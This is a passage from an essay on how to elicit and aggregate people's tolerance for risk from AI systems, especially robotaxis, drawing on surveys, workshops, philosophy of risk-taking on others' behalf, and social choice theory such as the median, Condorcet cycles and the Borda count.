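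Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China. To investigate why people want the extra safety, they asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride and told them that either the human driver or the self-driving car had "the average safety performance of all human drivers". On a scale from 1 to 10, the students rated the acceptability of the risk at 5.4 with the human driver and 4.7 with the car. Lower trust in the car's driving accounted statistically for the gap, but greater fear did not. An experiment with 273 Korean students showed the same pattern.

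One plausible explanation is that the students did not fully believe what they had read about the car's safety. When another 120 Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as an average driver, they found its risk as acceptable as the human driver's, although they still feared it more. If disbelief accounts for part of the demand for extra safety, a good safety record could reduce that demand. A regulator that wrote a permanent fivefold margin into law would then be requiring it even after the doubt behind it had faded.

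These are small differences among unrepresentative groups who had never used a self-driving car, and people find very small probabilities hard to judge. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the Tianjin researchers called their results "not conclusive". The press release had a less cautious title, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018). An engineering paper, *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, later cited the fourfold to fivefold figure in its account of what society requires.

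British surveys suggest that a much smaller improvement would win majority support. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a December 2024 survey by the consultancy DG Cities of a representative sample of 1,000 people. Only 3.7% said they would use a vehicle slightly less safe than a careful and competent human driver. The share was 36.8% for an equally safe vehicle, 56.5% for a slightly safer one and about three-quarters for a much safer one. Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports that DG Cities also found support for widespread adoption rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the vehicles reduced deaths and serious injuries by 5%.

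The gap between a 5% reduction and the 75–80% implied by the Tianjin survey is too large to attribute to nationality alone. The British questions described an improvement, whereas the Chinese ones described a number of deaths. The baselines also differed, and a vehicle slightly safer than a careful driver may be much safer than an average one. The word "average" can also mislead. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most people rated their own driving as above average. Such people may assume that a vehicle described as "safer than the average driver" is no safer than they are.

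Even deciding what the rate should measure is harder for AI in general. In Noetel's survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier depends heavily on how one compares a risk per flight with a chance of catastrophe by 2100.

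### Payments, gambles and questionnaires

Questions about willingness to pay, which underlie the value of a statistical life, make people consider the cost of safety, unlike questions about acceptable death rates. However, richer people can offer more, and many people offer about the same sum for a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 as for one of 5 in 100,000. People also tend to demand much more to give up safety than they would pay to gain it. Design A would make pedestrians less safe, so the fair question for them is how much they would demand, and some may say that no sum is enough.

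Choices between gambles come closest to isolating risk attitude, because the researcher states the probabilities. A researcher could offer a regulator one design that kills 4 people every year and another that is equally likely to kill nobody or 8 people each year. If the regulator prefers the first, the researcher lowers the 8 until the regulator finds the two equally good. A regulator who finds them equally good at 6 would accept one more expected death a year in exchange for certainty about the number.

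Developers could use a user's answers to questions about risky choices to calibrate an agent to that user's risk attitude. But most experiments use modest sums of money, and a person's attitude to losing £10 may reveal little about their attitude to deaths. Answers also depend on wording, as people tend to choose the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as lives lost, even if the outcomes are identical.

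Noetel's survey included choices of roughly this kind. About 80% of respondents would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers are more informative than the aviation comparison because respondents had to give something up. But they don't separate risk attitude from values, because a risk-neutral person would also refuse the 1% gamble if they thought the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as the benefits were good.

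General risk questionnaires are much quicker. A common one asks people how willing they are to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers help predict some behaviour, such as smoking, but they often agree poorly with the same person's choices between gambles. A score of 7 also can't be converted into an acceptable number of deaths per mile. Someone may take risks with their savings but drive cautiously, or accept risks to themselves that they wouldn't impose on strangers.

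Questions about a specific technology can also end up measuring general attitudes. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers 17 countries and concerns cars that drive themselves only under certain conditions. It warns that some answers may reflect people's attitudes to innovation or vehicle technology more than a precise judgement of these cars.

### What people already do

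Inferring risk tolerance from observed behaviour avoids the gap between what people say and what they do. As Liu, Wang and Vincent explain, Starr proposed in 1969 that society has already found a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of its existing technologies. A new technology with similar benefits would then be acceptable at the same level of risk, so self-driving cars would only have to be as safe as human drivers.

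This inference works only if people know the risks they are taking and could avoid them. In the December 2024 British survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people had been killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. People who drive with that belief have knowingly accepted less than half of the real risk, and many have no good alternative to driving. The number of people who hail robotaxis is also limited evidence, because it indicates how much risk riders will accept but not how much pedestrians will.

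Operators also want to know how the public would react to a death, but they can only guess before one happens. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, to suppose that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but a Waymo car was directly involved in a fatal crash. Would society accept "a death potentially caused by a robot"? "I think that society will," she replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the challenge was to make sure society held companies to a high enough standard. She also said that people at Waymo talk about "when" such a crash will happen, not "whether", and plan for it.

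The timing was awkward, because news had come out the week before that the federal government was investigating reports of Waymo's cars not stopping for school buses. The newspaper's headline also left out the condition that road deaths had fallen overall, which made the remark sound more callous than it was. Mawakana was forecasting what other people would accept, and her company has a large stake in the forecast being right. The forecast is also vague, since "accept" could mean that people keep riding, that regulators leave the licence in place, or that the victim's family thinks the risk was justified, and the first two could happen without the third.

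### Deliberative groups

A deliberative group gives people time, information and a chance to hear each other's arguments before they answer. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) used this method to study Britain's "careful and competent" benchmark. Researchers held six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a rural community in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants watched a video about the technology, questioned an expert, saw casualty figures and discussed crash scenarios. They completed surveys before and after.

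Beforehand, 38% of participants thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark and 45% were unsure. Afterwards, 73% thought it was reasonable. But this increase is weak evidence that they had come to share a risk tolerance. Many had not realised that the phrase meant better than average, and they became more favourable when the facilitators showed them a graph that made this clear. Among the non-drivers in Stirling, some thought the standard should match the top 5% of drivers, while others thought half of all drivers already met it. People who agree on the phrase could therefore still accept very different death rates. The organisers' choice of graph, expert and scenarios may also have influenced the result, and 84 people are too few to represent the country.

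The workshops were more useful for showing why people disagreed. Most of the drivers believed that most British drivers were careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The casualty figures mainly reinforced these views, since evidence can settle a disagreement about beliefs only if people agree on what it shows. Participants who thought well of British drivers considered the number of casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, and those who didn't considered it high. Only some participants changed their minds, including a few rural non-drivers who came to think worse of human drivers.

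The parties must also trust whoever supplies the evidence. In the final survey, 35 participants said they would most trust independent certification or audits as evidence of safety, and 16 chose real-world crash outcomes. Participants generally distrusted information from manufacturers, so an operator's own forecast might do little to change their beliefs, even if it were accurate.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* also cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, which found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did. This fits the non-drivers' low opinion of human driving. The people most exposed to traffic are therefore not always the strictest party, and a real pedestrians' association might be more welcoming to robotaxis than the invented one.

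Participants talked about safe driving as anticipating hazards, leaving space and driving at the right speed for the conditions, and seldom in terms of death rates. When they discussed crash scenarios, they usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. One non-driver disagreed, arguing that nobody bans all human drivers after one accident and that automated cars deserve the same chance. If people naturally judge driving by how the car behaves, a questionnaire that asks for an acceptable death rate may partly create the preference it records. The department intended the findings to inform its draft safety principles. It opened a consultation on those principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June.

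### Simulated stakeholders

Surveys and workshops take time and money, so some researchers have asked language models to stand in for the people involved. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) did this for a medical diagnosis assistant, a self-driving vehicle system and a fraud detector. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed nine stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, nurses and patients for the diagnosis assistant. Another tool built on a language model then predicted which risks in a standard catalogue applied to each stakeholder. The researchers reworded each prompt in six ways, ignored any wording that produced no risks, and kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared for all the other wordings.

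The study counted a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders disagreed about whether something was a risk. Stakeholders were in conflict over 14 of 25 risks (56%) for the self-driving system, 20 of 30 (67%) for the fraud detector and 10 of 47 (21%) for the medical assistant.

No real patients, passengers or regulators took part. The prompts for a given system differed mainly in the role they named, so the results show how a model's output changes with the role. Some of that variation may reflect what real people in those roles have written, but some may come from stereotypes or chance. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations.

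The counting rule also counts chance differences as conflict. Suppose nine stakeholders held identical views and the procedure recorded each view correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. All nine records would match for only about 39% of risks, so the researchers would report conflict over the other 61%, slightly more than they found for the self-driving system.

The method also recorded only whether something was a risk, not how much of it a stakeholder would accept. All five parties in the robotaxi example would agree that a pedestrian's death is a risk, so the method would not reveal the conflict between the operator's ceiling of 8 and the city's ceiling of 0.

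Simulations may still help researchers prepare for interviews. The tool generates reasons for its judgements, and these might suggest, for instance, that having a human review every decision would reassure one stakeholder but not another. An interviewer could then ask real people about human review. But researchers would need to ask real riders to find out whether a lower fare would make up for a slower trip.

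## Whose attitude to risk the system should follow

A car can follow only one attitude to risk in a given manoeuvre, so if the riders, the company and the regulator have different attitudes, someone has to decide whose the car will follow.

Thoma calls the general question the *moral proxy problem*. An AI system that cannot itself bear moral responsibility decides on behalf of some human, and it is often unclear which one. A self-driving car might stand in for its user, or for the kind of driver it replaces, who would face a given dangerous situation at most once. It might also stand in for the designer or the regulator, who decides how thousands of cars will handle that situation. Many writers on self-driving cars assume without argument that the car stands in for its user, for instance when they ask the public what a car should do in a single unavoidable crash. This assumption matters because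 a choice can be reasonable from one point of view and unreasonable from another, as Thoma illustrates with two cases.

### One choice and many

An automated rescue centre has one team and must choose which of two accidents to send it to. At the first, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral system takes the gamble because it saves more people on average (1.5). Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue even after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Their choice is even harder to fault if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the gamble would still save slightly more people on average (1.02).

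This caution differs from ordinary caution about money. The person in Thoma's earlier example may have taken the certain £100 because it would do them more good than a further £200. But the third person saved matters as much as the first, so choosing the certain rescue shows *pure risk aversion*, which is risk aversion that persists even when every unit counts equally.

Now suppose a designer must set one policy for 100 such rescues, each with an independent outcome. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if at most 33 of the gambles succeed. The chance of that is about 0.04%, well below Thoma's upper bound of 0.5%. Insisting on the certain rescue now looks unreasonable, because it almost guarantees that more people die.

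In the other case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. A car carrying two people is coming up behind it in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying causes 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma expects many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

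Over 100,000 independent repetitions, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is about 0.13%, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%. Thoma reports the first figure as "<0.1%", but the small difference does not affect her argument, since the chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying is only about 1 in 10,000.

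The lane-change case is weaker evidence about risk attitudes than the rescue case. Someone might stay in the lane because steering into danger feels more like killing than failing to steer away from it does. Thoma stipulates that all other moral factors are equal, but such factors may still influence people's intuitions. The rescue case avoids this problem because the centre has to send its team somewhere.

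People often refuse a single gamble but accept a long series of the same gamble. The economist Paul Samuelson discussed this pattern in 1963, and expected utility theory cannot easily account for it in one person. Thoma's user and designer can differ in this way without being inconsistent, because they are different people with different choices to make.

The number of repetitions needed to make caution unreasonable depends on the gamble. With a 34% chance of saving three, 100 gambles save 102 people on average, but the chance of saving fewer than the 100 saved by caution is still about 46%. It would take about 27,000 independent rescues to bring the chance of doing worse than caution down to 1%. So a designer whose cars will meet some rare situation only a few dozen times can't appeal to the long run to justify gambling for a slightly better average.

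### When failures come together

All of these calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 rescues succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all rely on the same weather forecast. The designer then chooses between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or nobody. Caution looks reasonable again, because repeating the choice no longer reduces the risk.

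| Number of rescues | Saved for certain | Average saved by gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer, if independent | Same chance, if all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% | 50% |

Much weaker links also matter. If every pair of rescues has a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always succeed or fail together, the chance that 100 gambles save fewer than 100 people rises from 0.04% to roughly 1 in 6. Adding thousands more rescues would hardly lower that chance.

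Cars that share software can fail together in two ways. A faulty update may cause many crashes in the same week, or the software may misjudge the same thing in every car, causing crashes on different days. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the true risk of a fatal crash when changing lanes is 0.05%, and a 5% chance that the software misjudges approaching cars and the true risk is 1.05%. The average is still 0.1%, and 100,000 lane changes still cause 200 expected deaths, but there is now a 1-in-20 chance of about 2,100 deaths. More driving would not average this out, but it would expose the mistake so that the company could correct it.

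Thoma states the independence assumption openly, so this is a limit on her argument, not an error in it. Her argument supports risk neutrality about a fleet's thousands of unrelated manoeuvres, but not about a decision that affects the whole fleet at once, such as releasing an update. The same designer can sensibly hold both attitudes, for example by making each car risk-neutral about separate lane changes while judging the software as a whole with a tail-risk measure, which concentrates on the worst results.

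The problem extends beyond cars. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, observe that automated systems are often fast, numerous and correlated, and they cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading. They also expect a few companies and models to dominate AI agents at first, so a handful of systems may make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. If a million users' agents run on one model, a flaw in how it handles risk could make many of their small gambles fail at the same time.

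### The case for following the user

The best argument for following the user is that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh risks. If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, a company or government that imposes one takes sides in a dispute it has no special standing to settle. It can stay neutral by letting people decide for themselves. Some philosophers have therefore proposed personal ethics settings for self-driving cars, and Thoma points out that the same reasoning supports personal *risk* settings.

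She also argues that if the law or public opinion is going to blame users for what their cars do, it seems unfair to give them cars whose choices make sense only across thousands of journeys. Users are also closer to the harm than designers are. They decide to send the car out, and they may see the crash and have to live with the memory, so they may feel responsible even for a choice they would never have made. This argument works only if users should be blamed, which many people dispute.

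Personal settings can also leave everyone worse off. Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that each owner might choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer that everybody chose a more altruistic one. Users would then have reason to accept a mandatory setting. But this solution does not apply to Thoma's cases, because the outcomes there are independent, so a risk-averse user gains nothing from other people's risk neutrality.

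Respecting people's values may require respecting their attitudes to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma considers a patient who can either lose 2 years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18 years. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years. Suppose a doctor chooses the gamble for a patient who would have chosen the certain loss, and the patient loses nothing. The doctor gave the patient everything they wanted if their caution was only a strategy for living longer, but deprived them of something if they also cared about not being exposed to the gamble.

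The case for deferring to users' attitudes to risk is strong if they value the chances themselves. It is much weaker if their caution is only a strategy for reaching their goals, since they may be happy for an adviser to be bolder. Autonomy may still give people a claim to decide how others pursue those goals for them, but that depends on how much the strategy matters to them. Thoma gives the trivial example of a shopper who habitually takes the left-hand of two identical lettuces, a habit nobody would think a helper must copy. Real attitudes to risk probably mix values and strategy, and an interviewer would have trouble separating them.

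### The case for following the aggregate

Designers make the choice many times, so treating a fleet as a collection of separate drivers would mean ignoring deaths they can predict and prevent. In the lane-change case, they would accept about 100 more deaths per 100,000 occurrences so that each car could behave as a cautious driver might. A person harmed by that policy could reasonably ask why following a driver's attitude to risk justified the extra deaths.

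The role of luck also supports this view. Two owners may use identical cars in the same way, yet only one of the cars may ever meet a stumbling pedestrian. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argued that it would be unfair to blame the unlucky owner alone, and proposed holding all users of such cars collectively responsible. Thoma notes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness. Whoever is responsible for the whole fleet has good reason to judge it by its total results.

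This approach also has drawbacks. Cars will sometimes do things that most people would reject even after careful thought, and a company or regulator will control choices that individuals used to make. Critics may reasonably worry about that concentration of control, although in Thoma's cases they have to weigh it against a near-certainty of fewer deaths.

Some people hope that frequent use will bring users' attitudes to risk closer to designers'. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse it once but accept it 100 times, because the average gain is $125 a flip. If AI agents let individuals make many more such choices, cautious people may themselves become nearly risk-neutral. That is plausible for small investments but less so for fatal crashes, which a single user will rarely if ever face.

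### Caution as a default

A designer may not know users' attitudes to risk, or may have to choose one setting for people who differ. The philosopher Lara Buchak recommends caution in that situation. As Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, under her *Risk Principle* someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude.

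In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm but causes intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice leaves moderate pain in a spasm and mild pain in a pulled muscle. Buchak says that someone who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

Her theory measures caution with a *risk function*, r, which converts the probability p of getting the better outcome into a weight. For a gamble with two outcomes:

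value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

A risk-neutral person weights the better outcome by its probability, so r(p) = p, while a cautious person gives it less weight. Buchak suggests that caring about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That weighting gives r(½) = 1/6. In the single rescue, the gamble is then worth 0 + 1/6 × 3 = 0.5 lives, so the certain rescue is the better choice.

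The same person would take the gambles if there were 100 independent rescues. The worse half of the possible totals averages about 138 people saved, and the better half about 162. With the worse half weighted five times as heavily as the better half, the gambles are worth about 142 lives, compared with the certain 100. If all the rescues succeed or fail together, the gambles are worth only 50. So even someone who accepts Buchak's default has to decide whether to apply it to each choice or to the total, and has to know how correlated the outcomes are.

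Buchak defends the default by claiming that nobody could reasonably complain about someone being too careful on their behalf. If the seat belts in a shared car are broken, the driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to delay the trip for the repair. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution can also wrong people. An investor whose adviser avoids every risk will probably retire with less money, and can reasonably complain about losing the chance of more. Treating losses as worse than missed gains already assumes the caution that Buchak wants to justify. The seat-belt example is persuasive mainly because a short delay does so little harm.

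Buchak has since offered another defence, which treats a person's possible future selves almost as separate people and gives priority to the worst-off among them. Thoma objects that this seems to justify caution even when the person is known to prefer the gamble, contrary to the other half of Buchak's principle. Hecht adds that a gamble may be a vulnerable person's only chance of a minimally decent life. A cautious default could deny them that chance.

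Mogensen identifies a further difficulty when the choice affects a group. Suppose two people can either each have a welfare level of 5 for certain, or face a coin flip that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both are cautious, with r(p) = p², so each values the flip at ¼ × 11 = 2.75 and prefers the certain 5. Yet the flip guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10, so someone who respects both people's attitudes must choose the lower total, even though both totals are certain.

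Mogensen argues that the ideal behind Buchak's principle, making choices that can be justified to each person, favours the certain 5s. People who judge a choice only by its total welfare can't accept that. An operator that maximises total benefit therefore cannot also claim to respect its customers' attitudes to risk, even if they all have the same one.

### Any reasonable attitude

Permissivists think people choosing for others may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. Doctors and financial advisers already have some of this freedom. A doctor need not order every test an anxious patient wants, and an adviser may decline to help a client put all their savings into cryptocurrency.

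The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that decision-makers may choose more cautiously for others than those people would for themselves, because decision-makers feel responsible for bad outcomes that happen while they are in charge. Thoma replies that if decision-makers are free to choose the attitude to risk, that freedom would seem to permit extra boldness as well as extra caution.

A meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), which Thoma discusses, found that people's choices for others had relatively little connection to their predictions of what those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less. Permissivism is the only position that doesn't imply that people regularly fail in their duties when they choose for others. This supports permissivism only modestly, since people may well be failing. Permissivism is also more attractive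 for a doctor with no stake in the outcome than for a company that earns more when its cars drive faster.

Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about AI in therapy, proposes a mixed approach. Zhou argues that a decision-maker who knows patients' attitudes to risk should follow them. Otherwise, the decision-maker must maximise expected utility in frequent decisions. In rare ones, they may adopt any permissible attitude if the decision affects few people, but must avoid risk if it affects many. This fits Thoma's cases well. However, a frequent decision can behave like a rare one if its outcomes are correlated, so a fleet operator would need to consider correlation as well as frequency.

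### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues turn these positions into two models for designing AI agents. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* helps the user get good results, but its developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name suits the proxy model, since other people will take its behaviour as that person's own. Investment funds are closer to tools. One broker's guide offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios, and investors can see how each would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The aggressive portfolio would have returned 10.0% a year, against 8.1% for the conservative one, but with a maximum loss of 44.4% instead of 14.0%.

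A developer could also choose a design between the two models, such as copying each user's attitude but refusing extreme settings, starting everyone at a default that adapts a little, or varying the agent's caution with the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues support limits on reckless settings, though they don't think one limit could suit every use. A car should not adopt the attitude of a driver who likes to go 30 mph over the speed limit. They also doubt that a developer could responsibly offer a financial agent that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets.

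Limiting the risk setting is not enough, because caution about one outcome can produce recklessness about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who is very averse to being late. A car that copied this attitude might drive 30 mph over the speed limit to have the best chance of arriving on time. A risk setting therefore has to specify which outcomes it covers, since the label "cautious" would be misleading if the setting covered only punctuality.

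Copying a user's attitude to risk is also technically difficult. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the evidence behind three ways an agent could learn it: imitating what the user does, following an instruction such as "be risk-averse", or fitting a model to the user's choices between gambles. In experiments by Holt and Laury, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, so a risk-neutral agent would differ from most of its users. But no formal theory of risk fits everyone, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

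Clatterbuck and colleagues found in their review that people's actual behaviour was a more valid guide to their attitudes to risk than their hypothetical choices. General self-reports were coarse but more reliable than choices between gambles, so a model fitted to choices between gambles could match a user's answers closely and still choose badly for them elsewhere. They therefore suggest sorting users into a few broad classes, either as the final setting or as a starting point for further learning. This favours offering a menu of tools over trying to copy each person's attitude closely.

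*AlphaAgents* (2025), which used language models to choose shares, provides similar evidence from a small demonstration. The same agent recommended selling a company's shares when told to be risk-averse and buying them when told to be risk-neutral. However, telling agents to be risk-seeking produced nearly the same results as telling them to be risk-neutral, and the researchers dropped the risk-seeking setting from their final evaluation. A menu of risk settings can therefore include options that barely differ in practice. Developers can guard against this by testing each setting and publishing its record. For an AI travel agent, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest reporting how many flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports.

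### Bystanders

Letting users set the system's attitude to risk is hardest to defend when the risk falls on bystanders, who chose neither the user nor the setting. Thoma notes that imposing a setting on a user is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully the user's. People have a strong claim to decide how much risk to take with their own savings, but a much weaker claim to decide how much risk a pedestrian should face.

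Thoma's lane change is a case of this kind, because the passenger is safe whatever the car does. Deferring to the people at risk doesn't settle the choice either, because the pedestrian wants the car to change lanes and the two people in the other car want it to stay in its lane. Their attitudes to risk make no difference, since each will either live or die and wants the lower chance of dying.

They might agree if none of them knew which of the three people they would be. Staying would then give each a 0.1% chance of death, and changing lanes about 0.067%. A cautious person and a bold one would both prefer the lower figure, so both would make the risk-neutral choice even if the situation arose only once. This reasoning assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each position. Someone who walks everywhere and never rides in a car could reject that assumption, and would have reason to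 want a separate limit on pedestrian deaths.

This reasoning also complicates the case for caution about shared faults. The steady fleet that kills 4 people every year and the one that risks killing 400 at once give each resident the same average chance of death, so residents who cared only about their own survival would have no preference. The reason to avoid the disaster must be its other effects, such as overwhelmed hospitals or the loss of a service that was saving lives. These effects would harm the whole city, so a public body is better placed to weigh them than a rider choosing a setting.

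A developer's choices about risk can affect bystanders. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, according to a report by American investigators, would probably have prevented the crash. The replacement system delayed hard braking by one second, partly to avoid false alarms. The test driver later said she had believed the original system was working. So even the person supervising the car may have misunderstood how it handled risk, and the pedestrian had no way of knowing.

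Risk settings can also put pressure on people who would never choose them. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves 20 mph over the limit, and that cautious drivers speed up because going much slower than everyone else is dangerous. Many agents set to take more risk could create the same pressure on a road or in a market.

Suppose each rider in the invented robotaxi fleet could choose between Design A's quick trip and Design B's slower one, and that each design's pedestrian deaths were proportional to its number of trips. If everyone chose A, 3 pedestrians would die each year, and if everyone chose B, 1 would. Human drivers would kill 2. Pedestrians would therefore be in more danger than before the robotaxis arrived if more than half of the trips used A.

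The operator could still let riders decide matters that affect mainly themselves, such as how early to set off for the airport. Driving speed is different, because it affects the safety of everyone near the car. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb can't tell which setting the rider in an approaching car has chosen.

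## Rules for combining incompatible targets

Pedestrians cannot opt out of the risk from cars on the street, so the hypothetical fleet needs a single limit on deaths that covers everyone. The operator wants a limit of 8, the riders 7, the regulator 4, the pedestrians' association 2 and the city 0. An *aggregation rule* combines several targets or preferences into one, and the simplest rules use only these five numbers.

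### The strictest, the average and the middle

Taking the strictest number ensures that nobody faces more risk from the fleet than they accept, but here it sets the ceiling at 0, which closes the service and leaves the 10 deaths a year under human drivers. The rule also gives the city complete control, because the other four parties can't raise the ceiling. It makes more sense for products that people can easily do without, such as a new toy, because banning one doesn't send anybody back to something more dangerous.

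The mean takes account of every party's ceiling. Here it is 4.2, which rules out Design A and permits B. However, the mean rewards exaggeration. If the operator claims 18 instead of 8, the mean rises to 6.2 and the operator can run A. The stricter parties can exaggerate too, but they cannot claim a ceiling below 0. If the regulator and the association both responded by claiming 0, the mean would drop to 5, and the operator could make A permissible again by claiming 23.

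The median, the middle number when the five are in order, is 4, which also permits B. No party can gain by lying about its number. The median stays at 4 whether the operator claims 8, 18 or 1,000, because all three are above the middle. The operator can move the median only by claiming less than 4, which would lower the ceiling it wants to raise. The association and the city can move it only by claiming more than 4, which would raise the ceiling they want to lower. The regulator already has the number it wants.

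This argument relies on each party having *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that it likes the ceiling it named best and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. The median then also beats any other ceiling in a majority vote between the two, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Here, the regulator, the association and the city would choose 4 over 5, and the operator, the riders and the regulator would choose 4 over 3.

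Real preferences can have two peaks. Suppose the operator's contract obliges it to run a service whenever some design meets the ceiling, and Design C would lose so much money that the operator would rather close. Suppose also that the regulator wants a ceiling of 1 and the association wants 0. If everyone reports honestly, the numbers are 8, 7, 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 1 and the operator must run Design C. The operator can lower the median to 0 and close the service by claiming to want 0.

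Even when preferences are single-peaked, the median depends on which parties are included. If two carmakers joined the five parties and both asked for 8, the median would rise to 7 and permit Design A. A party may therefore gain by bringing in allies, even if it can't gain by exaggerating.

### Several issues at once

The parties also care about speed, cost and who gets hurt. Suppose they have settled on a ceiling of 4, and three of them must choose among three new designs that meet it. The riders want the shortest trips, the regulator wants the fewest deaths, and the association wants the fewest pedestrian deaths.

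| Design | Average trip | Expected deaths a year | Pedestrians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 22 minutes | 4 | 1 |
| F | 24 minutes | 3 | 1.5 |
| G | 26 minutes | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The riders and the association prefer E to F, the riders and the regulator prefer F to G, and the regulator and the association prefer G to E. Majority voting therefore produces a *Condorcet cycle*, in which each option loses to another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this can happen even when every individual's preferences are consistent.

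Whoever sets the order of the votes can then pick the winner. A chair who wants E puts F against G first. F wins, then loses to E. This also brings back the incentive to lie. The regulator likes E least and can stop it by voting for G over F in the first round, because G then beats E. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that such instability is normal when a vote covers several issues at once, and that a chair who controls the agenda can in most cases lead voters from any policy to any other.

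Voting on each issue separately avoids the circle but can give the engineers targets that no single design meets. One majority might vote for 20-minute trips and another for at most 4 deaths, when the only design with 20-minute trips kills 6 people.

Two famous theorems explain why no cleverer voting rule removes these problems. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Arrow asked for a rule that works for every possible set of rankings and meets three conditions:

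- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. A majority vote still works when there are only two options. Choosing the median target works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each party has a preferred target and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. A group can also use more information than rankings contain, such as how strongly each party feels.

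Another solution is to drop the second condition, as the *Borda count* does. Each party gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower. Between Designs A and B, B wins by 3 points to 2, since only the operator and the riders prefer A. Now suppose the operator adds A2, a copy of A with a rougher ride, which everyone ranks just below A. A then gets 2 points each from the operator and the riders and 1 point from each of the other three parties, making 7. B gets 2 points from each of those three, making 6, so adding A2 changes the winner from B to A.

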